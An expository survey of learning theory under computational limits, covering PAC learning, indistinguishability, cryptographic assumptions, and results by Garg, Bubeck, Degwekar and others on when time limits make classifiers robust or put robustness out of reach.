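# Time-Bounded Adversaries in Learning Theory: What Limits on Computing Time Let Us Prove about Robustness and Watermarks

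## Learning tasks, adversaries and limits on computing time

In learning theory, a time-bounded adversary is an attacker who may use any strategy that fits within a stated amount of computation. The idea comes from cryptography, most of which depends on it. Machine learning researchers use it to study adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong), backdoors (hidden behaviours that a model's trainer can trigger later) and watermarks (hidden marks that let an owner recognise a model or its outputs). In each setting, one party tries to protect or hide something that another tries to break or find, and what researchers can prove depends on how long each side may compute.

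Some proofs show that a defence holds because the attacker runs out of time. Others show that a robust classifier exists but that no learner can find it in time, which helps the attacker. In a more recent theorem, the outcome depends on how much computing time the learner and the attacker each have. One line of work on watermarks concludes that no realistic limit on the attacker's computing time would protect the strongest kind of watermark. Comparing these results requires common definitions, most of which are about forty years old.

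### Learning from samples

A learning task consists of a data distribution D, which governs what inputs turn up and how often, and a correct labelling h, which gives each input a 0 or a 1. Inputs are strings of n bits, a form that any image or message can take. The learner receives samples, that is, pairs (x, h(x)) in which x comes at random from D, and produces a classifier f. The error of f is the probability that it disagrees with h on a fresh input from the same source:

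err(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)], for x from D.

A spam filter with an error of 0.02 mislabels 2% of ordinary messages. Because error is an average over ordinary inputs, the same filter may still fail on every message a spammer writes carefully.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a definition of learning such a labelling, which developed into the standard model, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives its modern form. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of possible labellings if, for every labelling in the class, every distribution D and every pair of tolerances ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a classifier whose error is at most ε. The learner needs ε because very rare inputs may never appear among the samples, and δ because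 the samples may be very unrepresentative. The definition takes into account the number of samples and the running time, and it doesn't allow a learner to save running time by producing a classifier that is slow to evaluate.

A conjunction is a labelling such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off". Suppose this is the true labelling, on inputs of four bits. The learner starts with the strictest possible rule, which requires every bit to be both on and off, and removes each requirement that a positive example contradicts. The positive example 1100 removes the requirements that bits 1 and 2 be off and that bits 3 and 4 be on. A second positive example, 1001, removes the requirements that bit 2 be on and that bit 4 be off. This leaves "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off". Each example takes only a few steps per bit, so the procedure is fast.

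A classifier with error above ε agrees with all m independent samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class has N members, the chance that any classifier with error above ε agrees with every sample is below N·e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε, so that many samples are enough. On ten bits there are 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions, so for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 312 samples are enough. On twenty bits there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, but 532 samples are still enough.

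Neither figure depends on D, and Valiant illustrated why with an urn that holds a known number of kinds of marble in unknown proportions. With ten kinds, his bound shows that after about 2,900 draws one can be 99 per cent sure that the kinds not yet seen make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. A kind that the draws have missed is probably rare, so missing it matters little.

The number of members is not a useful measure for an infinite class, so the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is used instead. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Consider rules on the number line that label everything between two endpoints 1 and everything else 0. These intervals can give two points any of the four possible labellings, but they cannot shatter three points, because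 no interval includes the outer two and leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals. For a finite class, shattering d points takes 2^d different members, so the dimension never exceeds the logarithm of the size of the class, as *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) records. The dimension is therefore at most 15 for conjunctions on ten bits. Servedio notes that, up to constant factors, the VC dimension determines how many samples PAC learning requires and how many suffice.

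A learner can have enough samples to learn a class but too little time to do it. Polynomially many samples are enough even for the class of all labellings that a polynomial-size program can compute. The learner must then find a member of the class that fits the samples, and the obvious method, trying every candidate, takes exponential time. A learner with unlimited time can find a fit this way, but for rich classes a fast learner probably cannot find one by any method. Most of the results on robustness and backdoors use this gap in one direction or the other.

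In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) relax the PAC requirement that the learner cope with every distribution. They represent the learner's prior knowledge as a probability distribution over pairs (D, h), and require low error only on a single pair drawn from it. They do this because deep networks can express such rich classes that ordinary PAC bounds explain little about how well the networks perform.

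### Who moves first, and who sees what

The learner turns samples into a classifier. The attacker tries to make the classifier err, to hide something in it, or to remove something from it. The defender, who is often also the learner, tries to prevent this. Theorists model the contest as a game because a player who moves second can adapt to the first player's move.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness through a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger first collects samples, trains a classifier and draws a fresh input x. The attacker receives x and can query the classifier but can't see inside it. The attacker then returns an altered input x′, and wins if x′ is close to x and the classifier misclassifies x′. The classifier is robust against a given kind of attacker if no attacker of that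 kind wins much more often than some base rate.

Głuch and colleagues take the roles of verifier and prover from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which the verifier questions the prover and judges the answers. They call the verifier Alice and the prover Bob. Which of them moves first depends on the property being studied.

| At stake | First move | What the other party sees | What happens next |
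|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on a model | Alice trains a classifier and prepares queries | Bob sees the classifier and the queries | Bob labels the queries |
| Adversarial defence | Bob trains a classifier | Alice sees the classifier | Alice sends queries, and Bob decides whether he is under attack |
| Transferable attack | Alice prepares queries | Bob sees only the queries | Bob labels the queries |

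A party that sees the classifier here sees all of it, including its parameters, which is more access than the attacker has in Garg and colleagues' work. Bob is the attacker in the first row, because he wants to defeat the watermark by answering the queries correctly. Alice is the attacker in the other two rows.

A watermark on a model is a hidden behaviour that the owner plants in it so that they can later recognise a copy by querying the copy. A watermark on outputs is a hidden signal in the text or images that a model generates, which the holder of a key can detect.

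### Four ways to limit a party

A theorem may set no limit on the attacker's computing time. The attacker can then find any adversarial example that exists, by exhaustive search if necessary. Theorists call a guarantee against such an attacker information-theoretic.

The most common limit is polynomial time, which means that the running time is at most some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. In cryptography, n is usually the security parameter, a number tied to the key length that sets how hard a scheme should be to break. When n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30. Theorists conventionally treat polynomial time as feasible, though this is open to dispute.

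Super-polynomial time grows faster than every fixed power of n but need not be exponential. One example is n^(log n), which reaches 2^100 at n = 1,024 with logarithms to base 2. A hardness assumption covers only attackers within its stated time limit, so a problem that is hard for polynomial-time algorithms may still be solvable in n^(log n) steps. Servedio reports that Kharitonov needed a stronger assumption to show that a known learning algorithm for shallow circuits, which takes slightly more than polynomial time, is close to the best possible. He had to assume that factoring certain large numbers stays hard even for algorithms with some sub-exponential amount of time.

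The last kind of limit is an exact budget, which lets a party use at most S gates. "Polynomial" is too coarse for some theorems, because S and the square root of S are either both polynomial or both not. The main theorem of Głuch and colleagues sets a party with budget S against one with a budget of roughly the square root of S, so they count the gates of circuits.

Lecture notes for the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *CSCI 5440* (2012) describe a circuit as a network without loops in which each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of its inputs. The circuit's size is the number of gates. For example, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) tests whether exactly one of two bits is 1, and it uses four gates. Unlike running time, size does not depend on the machine or the programming language.

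Circuits have a second advantage. There are only finitely many circuits of any given size, so a contest between two parties with fixed size limits is a finite game, with a best strategy for each side. A circuit's size also limits how many samples it can use, because each sample needs its own gates. The drawback is that circuits slightly overstate what an attacker can do. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a party is a family of circuits, one for each n, and these circuits need not resemble each other. Otherwise, switching from running time to circuit size makes only a modest difference. According to lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a computation that takes t steps fits in a circuit of size at most proportional to t^2.

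### Telling two distributions apart

Many of the definitions require an attacker's inputs to "look like" ordinary data, or a model with a backdoor to "look like" a clean one. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) uses a coin toss to explain what theorists mean by this. Bob has to guess the result while the coin is spinning. The coin's motion already determines the outcome, but without instruments Bob is right half the time. He does no better with instruments if he has no time to process their readings. If the instruments are connected to a powerful computer, he may do much better. The randomness of the toss therefore depends on the observer's resources.

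The formal version is a game between a sender and a distinguisher. The sender flips a fair coin to choose between two distributions, draws an item from the chosen one, and gives it to the distinguisher, who guesses which distribution it came from. A blind guess wins with probability 1/2. A distinguisher that wins with probability 1/2 + γ has advantage γ. Two distributions are γ-indistinguishable for circuits of size S if no circuit of that size has an advantage above γ.

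Suppose one distribution is a single toss of a fair coin and the other is a single toss of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The best strategy is to guess "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails. It is right 60 per cent of the time when the coin is biased and 50 per cent when it is fair, so it wins with probability 0.55 and its advantage is 0.05. If each item is a run of 100 tosses, guessing "biased" at 55 heads or more wins about 84 per cent of the time, an advantage of 0.34. Some authors instead define advantage as the difference between the probabilities that the distinguisher answers "biased" in the two cases, as the University of Ottawa notes do. For the single toss, this is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. It is always twice the figure from the game, so readers comparing bounds from different papers have to check which convention each one uses.

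Computing power doesn't matter for these coins, since anyone can count heads. It matters when two distributions differ but finding the difference takes a long search.

### Theorems that rest on an assumption

Nearly every theorem about time-bounded attackers is conditional, of the form "if problem P is hard, then no attacker within the limit succeeds". The proof shows how to turn a successful attacker into a fast algorithm for P. Valiant gave an early example using an encryption scheme that stays secure even when an eavesdropper can obtain the encryptions of messages of their own choosing. If a fast algorithm could learn the encryption function from examples, the eavesdropper could use it to break the scheme. Secure encryption of this kind therefore implies that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn quickly.

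Researchers would prefer to prove that learning tasks are hard without relying on unproven assumptions, but Servedio explains why they cannot. If P equals NP, a computer can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A learner could then always find a classifier that fits its samples, and every reasonable class would be learnable in polynomial time. Any proof that learning such a class is hard would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is the central open question of complexity theory. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough for most purposes, because it would show only that some instances of a problem are hard. An attacker typically faces a key picked at random, so the typical instance has to be hard too.

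The weakest of the usual assumptions is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on a typical input. A function g is (S, ε)-one-way if no circuit of size S, given g(x) for a random x, has probability above ε of finding an input that g maps to the same value. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate, because inverting it means factoring the product.

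A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one. Any distinguisher that runs within the time limit has at most a small advantage in telling the output apart from truly random bits. Goldreich notes that generators secure against every polynomial-time distinguisher exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Digital signatures can also be built from one-way functions. The signer uses a secret key to sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key. An attacker within the time limit cannot sign a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on others.

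Learning parity with noise is itself a learning problem, in which the learner must find a secret set of positions from labelled inputs. The label of an input is 1 if an odd number of those positions are on. Without noise, Gaussian elimination (the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations) finds the secret set quickly. If noise flips each label with probability, say, one in ten, Gaussian elimination fails, and the assumption is that every other fast method fails too.

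Learning with errors is the analogous problem for whole numbers modulo some q. Each sample gives the learner a list of random numbers and a weighted sum of them, with secret weights and a small random error added. The assumption that either problem is hard implies that one-way functions exist. It is a stronger assumption, but cryptographers can build more from it, including forms of public-key encryption.

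### One claim against two attackers

Let G be a generator that stretches 3 bits to 6. An attacker can distinguish its output from random bits by listing every possible output and guessing "generated" whenever a string is on the list. G has eight seeds, so the list contains at most eight of the 64 six-bit strings. The attacker is always right about generated strings and is wrong about random strings at most one time in eight. If both kinds of string are equally likely, the attacker guesses correctly with probability at least 15/16, an advantage of at least 7/16 over random guessing.

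The same attack works on every generator, because there are too few seeds to produce every longer string. For seeds of k bits and outputs of m bits, the attack's advantage is at least (1 − 2^(k−m))/2, which is close to the maximum of 1/2 when the output is ten bits longer than the seed. The claim is therefore false against an attacker with unlimited computing time for every G that stretches its seed by more than a few bits.

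Now let the seed have 128 bits and the output 256. The full list of outputs has up to 2^128 entries, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who can check 2^60 of them, and who guesses "random" whenever the string is not among those, gains an advantage of less than one in 10^20. A cleverer circuit might do far better than searching a list. But if we assume that G is a pseudorandom generator against circuits of size S, with a permitted advantage of one in a billion, then no attacker with S gates can exceed that advantage, whatever method they use.

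## How a limit on the attacker's time can make defence possible

A short key cannot hide a long message from an attacker with unlimited time, who can try every key. People rely on such encryption anyway, because no real attacker has that much time. Garg and colleagues asked whether robust classification could work the same way. Earlier work on provable robustness had tried to rule out adversarial examples, but this is impossible for some distributions. If the inputs follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, for example, a small change is enough to turn almost any input into one that an imperfect classifier gets wrong. A defender can still hope that attackers with limited time will not find these adversarial examples.

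### Robust error against two kinds of attacker

Garg and colleagues define a game in which the attacker may change at most b bits of the input x. The attacker knows the correct label y and can draw further examples from the task. The classifier h may return a special symbol, ⋆, instead of a label when it detects tampering. An attacker who changes x to x′ wins if h gives x′ a wrong label, but loses if h returns ⋆. An attacker who leaves x unchanged wins if h returns anything other than y, including ⋆. Without this last rule, a classifier that returned ⋆ for every input would count as perfectly robust.

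The robust error of h is the best winning probability that any permitted attacker can achieve:

- R(b) is the robust error against unlimited attackers who change at most b bits.
- R(b, s) is the robust error against attackers who change at most b bits and are circuits of size at most s.

A classifier is computationally robust with error r at budget b if R(b, s) ≤ r + negl(n) for every polynomial s(n), where negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. R(b, s) cannot exceed R(b), because an unlimited attacker can use any strategy that a limited one can. Neither can be lower than the ordinary error, because the attacker can always leave x unchanged.

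The two figures can differ greatly for the same classifier. Suppose every input has a spare field of 256 bits, which is blank in ordinary data. The trainer picks a random 256-bit string, applies a one-way function g to it, stores the result z in the classifier and deletes the string. The classifier gives a wrong label if g maps the contents of the spare field to z, and a correct label otherwise. An unlimited attacker can try every string until one works, so R(256) is 1. An efficient attacker would have to invert g, so R(256, s) is negligible.

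This particular gap doesn't help a defender, because the trainer created the weakness. Garg and colleagues start with a classifier that already has a weakness and prevent efficient attackers from exploiting it, though attackers with unlimited computing time still can.

### Signing every input

The construction starts with any task whose inputs have d bits and a classifier h with ordinary error α. Against attackers who have unlimited computing time and change b bits, h has a much larger robust error, β. The first idea is to have the data source sign every input x with one secret key and have the classifier check the signature, so that an attacker who alters x would have to forge a new signature.

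This doesn't quite fit the definition of a learning task. The learner would need the public key, which is not part of the samples, and nobody without the secret key could generate new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore give each example its own keys:

1. Draw an example (x, y) from the original task.
2. Generate a new pair of keys and sign x with the secret one. The signature σ has ℓ(n) bits.
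3. Encode the public key as n bits with an error-correcting code, which lets a decoder recover the key even if someone has changed a fraction e of those bits.
4. Output x, σ and the encoded key together as the new input, with the old label y.

The new classifier decodes the public key and checks the signature. It returns h(x) if σ is a valid signature on x, and ⋆ otherwise.

The code guards against an attack that fresh keys make possible. An attacker could generate a key pair, sign an altered x with it and replace the old public key with the new one. With the encoding, replacing the key takes more than e·n changes.

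An efficient attacker who can make only e·n changes therefore cannot replace the original public key. If the attacker alters x but keeps σ, the check fails. To get an altered x past the check, the attacker would have to forge a signature, which succeeds with only negligible probability. If the attacker alters only σ or the encoded key, the classifier returns either h(x), as before, or ⋆. The attacker therefore wins only on inputs that h already got wrong, apart from a negligible chance of forgery.

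An unlimited attacker first finds an x′ within b bits of x that h gets wrong, and then tries all 2^ℓ(n) possible signatures until one is valid for x′. This takes at most b + ℓ(n) changes. The theorem accordingly gives two bounds for the new classifier:

R(e·n, s) ≤ α + negl(n) for every polynomial s, and R(b + ℓ(n)) ≥ β.

The first budget grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only like a power of log n. Signatures this short require the assumption that some one-way function is exponentially hard to invert, which is stronger than assuming that one-way functions exist.

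Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier h labels black-and-white images of 784 pixels. It errs on 2% of them, but on 90% when an unlimited attacker may change 20 pixels. Let signatures have 512 bits, and let the encoded key have 8,000 bits and tolerate changes to 10% of them. An efficient attacker who may change 800 bits, enough to replace the entire image, still wins only about 2% of the time. An unlimited attacker wins at least 90% of the time with 532 changes (20 pixels and the 512 bits of the signature). All the protection comes from the signature, and h itself is no better at recognising images.

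Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car, must always give an answer. For this case Garg and colleagues build a second task, in which the label is 1 if a signature is valid and 0 if it is not. Each input holds an encoded message, an encoded public key and n copies of the signature. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker who wants to turn a 1 into a 0 must spoil all n copies, which takes more changes than the budget of e·n allows. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature. The classifier's ordinary error is zero, and its robust error against efficient attackers is negligible. An attacker with unlimited computing time can forge one copy by changing at most ℓ(n) bits, and so wins on every input labelled 0, which is half of all inputs. The drawback is that this task is artificial from the start, whereas the first construction can be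 added to any task.

Both theorems compare attackers on one particular classifier, and another classifier for the same task might resist even attackers with unlimited computing time. Garg and colleagues can rule this out only for classifiers that a polynomial-time learner could produce, and they do so by starting from a task on which such learners never find a robust classifier.

### Why the gain depends on hard problems

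Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a learner's classifiers have robust error at most α against efficient attackers and at least β against unlimited ones, where β exceeds α by at least one over some polynomial. Suppose also that a fast program can draw examples from the task and check distances between inputs. Then some problems in NP are hard on average. Specifically, a fast program can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm can find one with more than negligible probability.

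The proof turns attacks into puzzles. To make each puzzle, the program trains a classifier, draws an example (x, y), and writes a formula whose solutions are the successful alterations of x. It can write this formula because a fast algorithm can check whether any proposed x′ succeeds. If α is 0.02 and β is 0.9, at least 90% of these puzzles have a solution, but an efficient algorithm solves at most 2% of them. To widen the gap, the program bundles many puzzles and requires solutions to 46% of them, halfway between the two figures. A large bundle almost always contains enough solvable puzzles, but an efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share of bundles. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once reduces the algorithm's chance of success to almost zero.

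An unconditional proof of such a gap would also prove that P differs from NP, as would an unconditional proof that learning is hard. The theorems on signed inputs therefore have to assume that some problem is hard.

The converse yields weaker puzzles than the construction assumes, because the program that generates them does not also produce their solutions. With a one-way function, whoever makes a puzzle knows its solution, just as someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors of the product. Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap in robust error always implies that one-way functions exist, and the question appears to be unsettled as of 2026.

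*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) answers the question for a related case, in which robust classifiers exist but efficient learners can't find them. It derives one-way functions from such tasks. In the proof, a fast program can generate altered inputs from each of the two classes, and the two kinds differ greatly, yet no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. This argument doesn't carry over to Garg and colleagues' question, because the altered inputs that matter there are exactly those that no efficient attacker can produce.

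### Images without signatures

Photographs do not normally come with signatures, and the construction would give them little protection if they did. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign an adversarial image and submit it as a new input, and the classifier will accept the signature. This attack is against the rules of the game only because it changes too many bits of the encoded key. Someone uploading a picture to a content filter faces no such limit. A single trusted key built into cameras would stop the attack, but that is ordinary authentication, and the filter would have to reject every unsigned picture.

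Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their construction modifies the task, and they leave natural problems such as image classification as an open question. They are optimistic because nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust learning. They also point out that the number of ways to alter a high-dimensional input is exponential, which leaves room for a large gap between efficient and exhaustive search.

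No work up to 2026 appears to prove a gap between time-limited and unlimited attackers for image classification with unmodified images. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that every learnable classification task, without modification, has either a defence against attackers with much smaller circuits or an attack that defeats all much smaller defenders. It does not show, however, that unlimited attackers would do better against the defence.

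In several settings, efficient attackers do about as well as unlimited ones. Two of Garg's co-authors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, had described one in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), where each coordinate of the input is drawn independently and distance is the number of coordinates changed. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) strengthened the result. If a classifier errs on a fraction ε of inputs, its polynomial-time attack moves a random input into the region of errors with probability at least 1 − δ, changing at most a constant times √(n·ln(1/εδ)) of the n coordinates. Even an unlimited attacker can improve only on the constant. With 10,000 coordinates and ε and δ both at 1%, √(n·ln(1/εδ)) is about 300. The attack goes through the coordinates in order and estimates how much each change would raise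 the chance of ending in an error. Neither the pixels in real images nor the parts of a signed input are independent, so this result does not contradict Garg and colleagues.

The evidence from neural networks is closer to practice. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random weights and a fixed number of layers. They proved that a single step along the network's gradient changes the classification with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs with d coordinates, the length of this step is within a constant factor of 1/√d times the input's length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1/√d is about 1/390. No attacker can succeed with a much smaller change, so limiting the attacker to polynomial time barely helps the defender here. However, the networks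 in the theorem are untrained, and training might change this.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a trained network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The result describes only the worst case, since the proof uses networks built to encode logical formulas, so it favours defenders less than it might seem to.

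Marro and Lombardi also compared seven fast attacks with an exact solver on about 2,200 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs), two standard datasets. On average, the nearest adversarial example the fast attacks found was 4.1% farther away than the true nearest one on MNIST, and 2.2% farther on CIFAR10. An unlimited attacker would therefore have gained very little. The networks were tiny, with at most about 80,000 parameters, because exact search becomes too slow on larger ones. The comparison also left out the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR10 examples on which the solver did not reach an exact answer, and the gap might be larger on those.

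The closest positive result concerns a different kind of error, in which a network maps two different inputs to almost the same output. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers. Every such network that meets the paper's other conditions makes this error on some pairs of inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close. These networks therefore have adversarial examples that efficient attackers can't find, and nobody has added anything to the inputs.

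However, these pairs are distinct inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, whereas Garg and colleagues study small changes that alter a label. The theorem also requires that no later layer compress its input. This rules out an ordinary ten-way classifier, so Bogdanov and colleagues tested a network that turns images of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison. The guaranteed gap between the best pairs that exist and those an efficient attacker can find grows roughly as 2^(n/m)/√(nm). In their test n was 784 and m was 256. The numerator is then about 8 and the denominator 448, so the theorem guarantees no gap for a network of that size.

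## How a limit on the learner's time can put robustness out of reach

Garg and colleagues limit the attacker's computing time. Limiting the learner's time can hurt the defender, because a robust classifier may exist but take too long to find. Some researchers think this is why trained models are so fragile. They can be right only if a shortage of samples is not the real obstacle and there are tasks on which no fast learner can find a robust classifier.

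### Robust learning without a time limit

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) settled how many samples robust learning needs in general. In its setting, each input x has a set U(x) of altered versions the attacker may choose from. For images, U(x) might contain every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most some small amount. The learner knows U. The attacker has unlimited time and succeeds if the classifier mislabels any member of U(x).

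Suppose the class has VC dimension d and one of its members has robust error zero. The theorem shows that, whatever U is, a number of samples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough to reach robust error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If no member has robust error zero, a number proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough to come within ε of the lowest robust error in the class. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case in which U(x) contains only x, and it already requires this many samples, so robustness requires no extra data up to constant factors. The best earlier bound, from 2019, grew exponentially with d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved the zero-error case slightly earlier by a different method.

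The obvious learner picks the member of the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the samples. This is an idealised form of adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on altered examples. It can fail even when the class has VC dimension 1, because for some such class and some U, no learner that outputs a member of the class succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner avoids this problem by running robust training on every subset of the m samples and labelling a new input by majority vote among the 2^m resulting classifiers.

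We can see why the vote works by leaving out one sample at a time. If the classifiers trained without sample i vote for the wrong label on z, an altered version of that sample, then at least half of them err on z. Every classifier trained with sample i gets z right, because robust training fits all altered versions of its samples. An error on z therefore means that the training subset lacked sample i. If q samples fail in this way, at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier with q/5 or more of these errors. Each such pattern of errors implies that at least q/5 particular samples were missing, so at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets can produce it. A class of VC dimension d allows only about (2.7q/d)^d patterns, which is too few to account for one subset in 16 unless q is at most 60d. With d = 10, at most 600 samples fail, regardless of the total number of samples. If there are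 60,000 samples, the average robust error is at most 1%.

The vote would then have 2^60,000 members. A random selection of subsets can replace the full list, and the number required grows with the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For halfspaces (rules that split space along a flat boundary) d* equals d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1, or about two million when d = 20. Montasser proved that some classes do require this many runs of robust training. On these, a learner that relies on robust training and runs it fewer than d* times has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many samples it has.

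These counts treat each run of robust training as a single step, although one run may take exponential time. If robust training is fast for a class such as halfspaces, then so is robust learning. Robust learning cannot be fast on the tasks below.

### A secret direction in a cloud of points

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

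- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too many samples.
- There are enough samples, but finding one takes too long.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argued that time was a likelier obstacle than data. If a set of N classifiers contains a robust one for every task in a family, a learner that tries all N needs a number of samples proportional only to log N. Robustness can still require extra data on particular distributions. In one known example, with two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, ordinary learning needs only one sample while robust learning needs at least about √d, but that gap is only polynomial.

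In a task built to show that time can be the obstacle, each input is a point in d dimensions. Along most directions, the coordinates follow a standard bell curve. Along k secret directions, they follow distribution A in class 0 and distribution B in class 1. A and B match the bell curve in mean, variance and many higher moments, but they concentrate on separate sets of values. Someone who knows the secret directions can tell the classes apart, even after small changes to the input, but to anyone else both classes seem to follow the bell curve in every direction.

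Adding a coordinate that equals 0 in class 0 and a small number ρ in class 1 makes ordinary learning easy, because a simple linear rule can recover the label from that coordinate. An attacker who can move an input by more than ρ can erase this label, so a robust classifier has to use the secret directions.

The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which use averages over the data instead of examining individual samples. Gradient descent, logistic regression and most other standard methods work this way. There are exponentially many possible sets of secret directions, all nearly perpendicular, and each query can detect only a tiny fraction of them. A robust learner of this kind therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. With unlimited time, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to learn robustly.

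The result needs no unproven assumption because it covers only statistical-query algorithms. Gaussian elimination, which is not one of them, quickly solves parity problems that they cannot solve quickly. Bubeck and colleagues believed their task was hard for every efficient algorithm but could not prove it. The robustness is also small compared with the size of the inputs. In d dimensions, the best classifier tolerates changes of length just under √(log d), while the inputs have length around √d. For a million dimensions, these lengths are roughly 4 and 1,000.

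### A task built on a pseudorandom generator

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, dealt with both weaknesses using a cryptographic assumption. They wanted a maximally robust classifier to exist, one that tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs.

They began with an ordinary pseudorandom generator G. Suppose G stretches 500 bits to 1,000, class 0 consists of random 1,000-bit strings, and class 1 consists of outputs of G. Given unlimited time, a classifier can label a string "generated" if it lies within 50 bit changes of some output. An attacker who can change up to 50 bits cannot change the label of an output, and can get a random string mislabeled only if it starts within 100 bit changes of an output. Because G has at most 2^500 outputs, fewer than one random string in 10 billion is that close. But no fast classifier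 can do noticeably better than chance, even without an attacker, because one that did would break G.

This added a fifth possibility to the list: a robust classifier exists and is easy to describe, but takes too long to run. To get a task on which only the search is slow, the researchers used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. They chose the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, and their task works as follows:

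1. Choose two large secret primes, p and q, that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Let N = pq.
2. Use a random seed to pick a starting number that is a square modulo N.
3. Take its square root modulo N, then the square root of the result, and so on, always choosing the root that is itself a square. Write 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one.
4. Let an example of class 1 be the seed followed by these bits, and an example of class 0 a random string of the same length.
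5. Add an extra coordinate that gives the label.

With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a starting number of 4, the roots are 9, 25 and 16, so the bits are 1, 1 and 0. (9² is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.) Anyone who knows p and q can compute the roots, regenerate the bits from the seed and compare them with the input. To everyone else, the bits look random even if they can see the seed, provided that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain other numbers. This condition is called the quadratic residuosity assumption.

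Suppose a fast learner could produce a classifier with 60% robust accuracy on this task. We could then use the learner to build a fast distinguisher between the generator's strings and random ones. The distinguisher receives N and a string w, which is random or generated with equal probability. It first makes its own training examples, which requires no secret because anyone can pick the last number in a sequence and square repeatedly to get the earlier ones. It trains the learner on these examples, puts a 0 in the label coordinate of w and runs the resulting classifier on the modified string. The attacker is allowed to overwrite the label, so the classifier must still be right at least 60% of the time. The distinguisher therefore has an advantage of at least 0.1 over guessing, which contradicts the assumption.

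The label coordinate can be arbitrarily small, so even robustness against tiny changes is out of reach. The hardness result also covers every form of classifier that is fast to evaluate. Servedio distinguishes such results from those that apply only to learners restricted to one form of classifier.

### Large changes, and classifiers too slow to run

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan pointed out a gap in this argument. A classifier that knows p and q can recognise an unaltered output quickly, but an attacker may have changed some of its bits. The classifier can undo a few changes by trying every possible set of them. In a string of 1,000 bits there are about 166 million ways to change three bits, but about 10^85 ways to change 50. Nobody knew a fast way to handle many changes, even with the trapdoor.

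Degwekar and colleagues closed this gap with an error-correcting code, building a similar task from any one-way function. Their task uses a pseudorandom function F, which is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random to any efficient observer without the key. Each example contains a random string x and one more bit, which is F(x) in class 0 and the opposite of F(x) in class 1. The code encodes x and this bit as m bits, so that a decoder can recover both even after m/8 of those bits are changed. The label again comes first, and the code does not protect it.

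If m is 8,000, a classifier with the key can undo 1,000 changes, compute F(x) and compare. A fast learner without the key can collect x and F(x) from thousands of examples, but these pairs don't help it predict F on a new string. Once the attacker overwrites the label, the learned classifier is right only about half the time.

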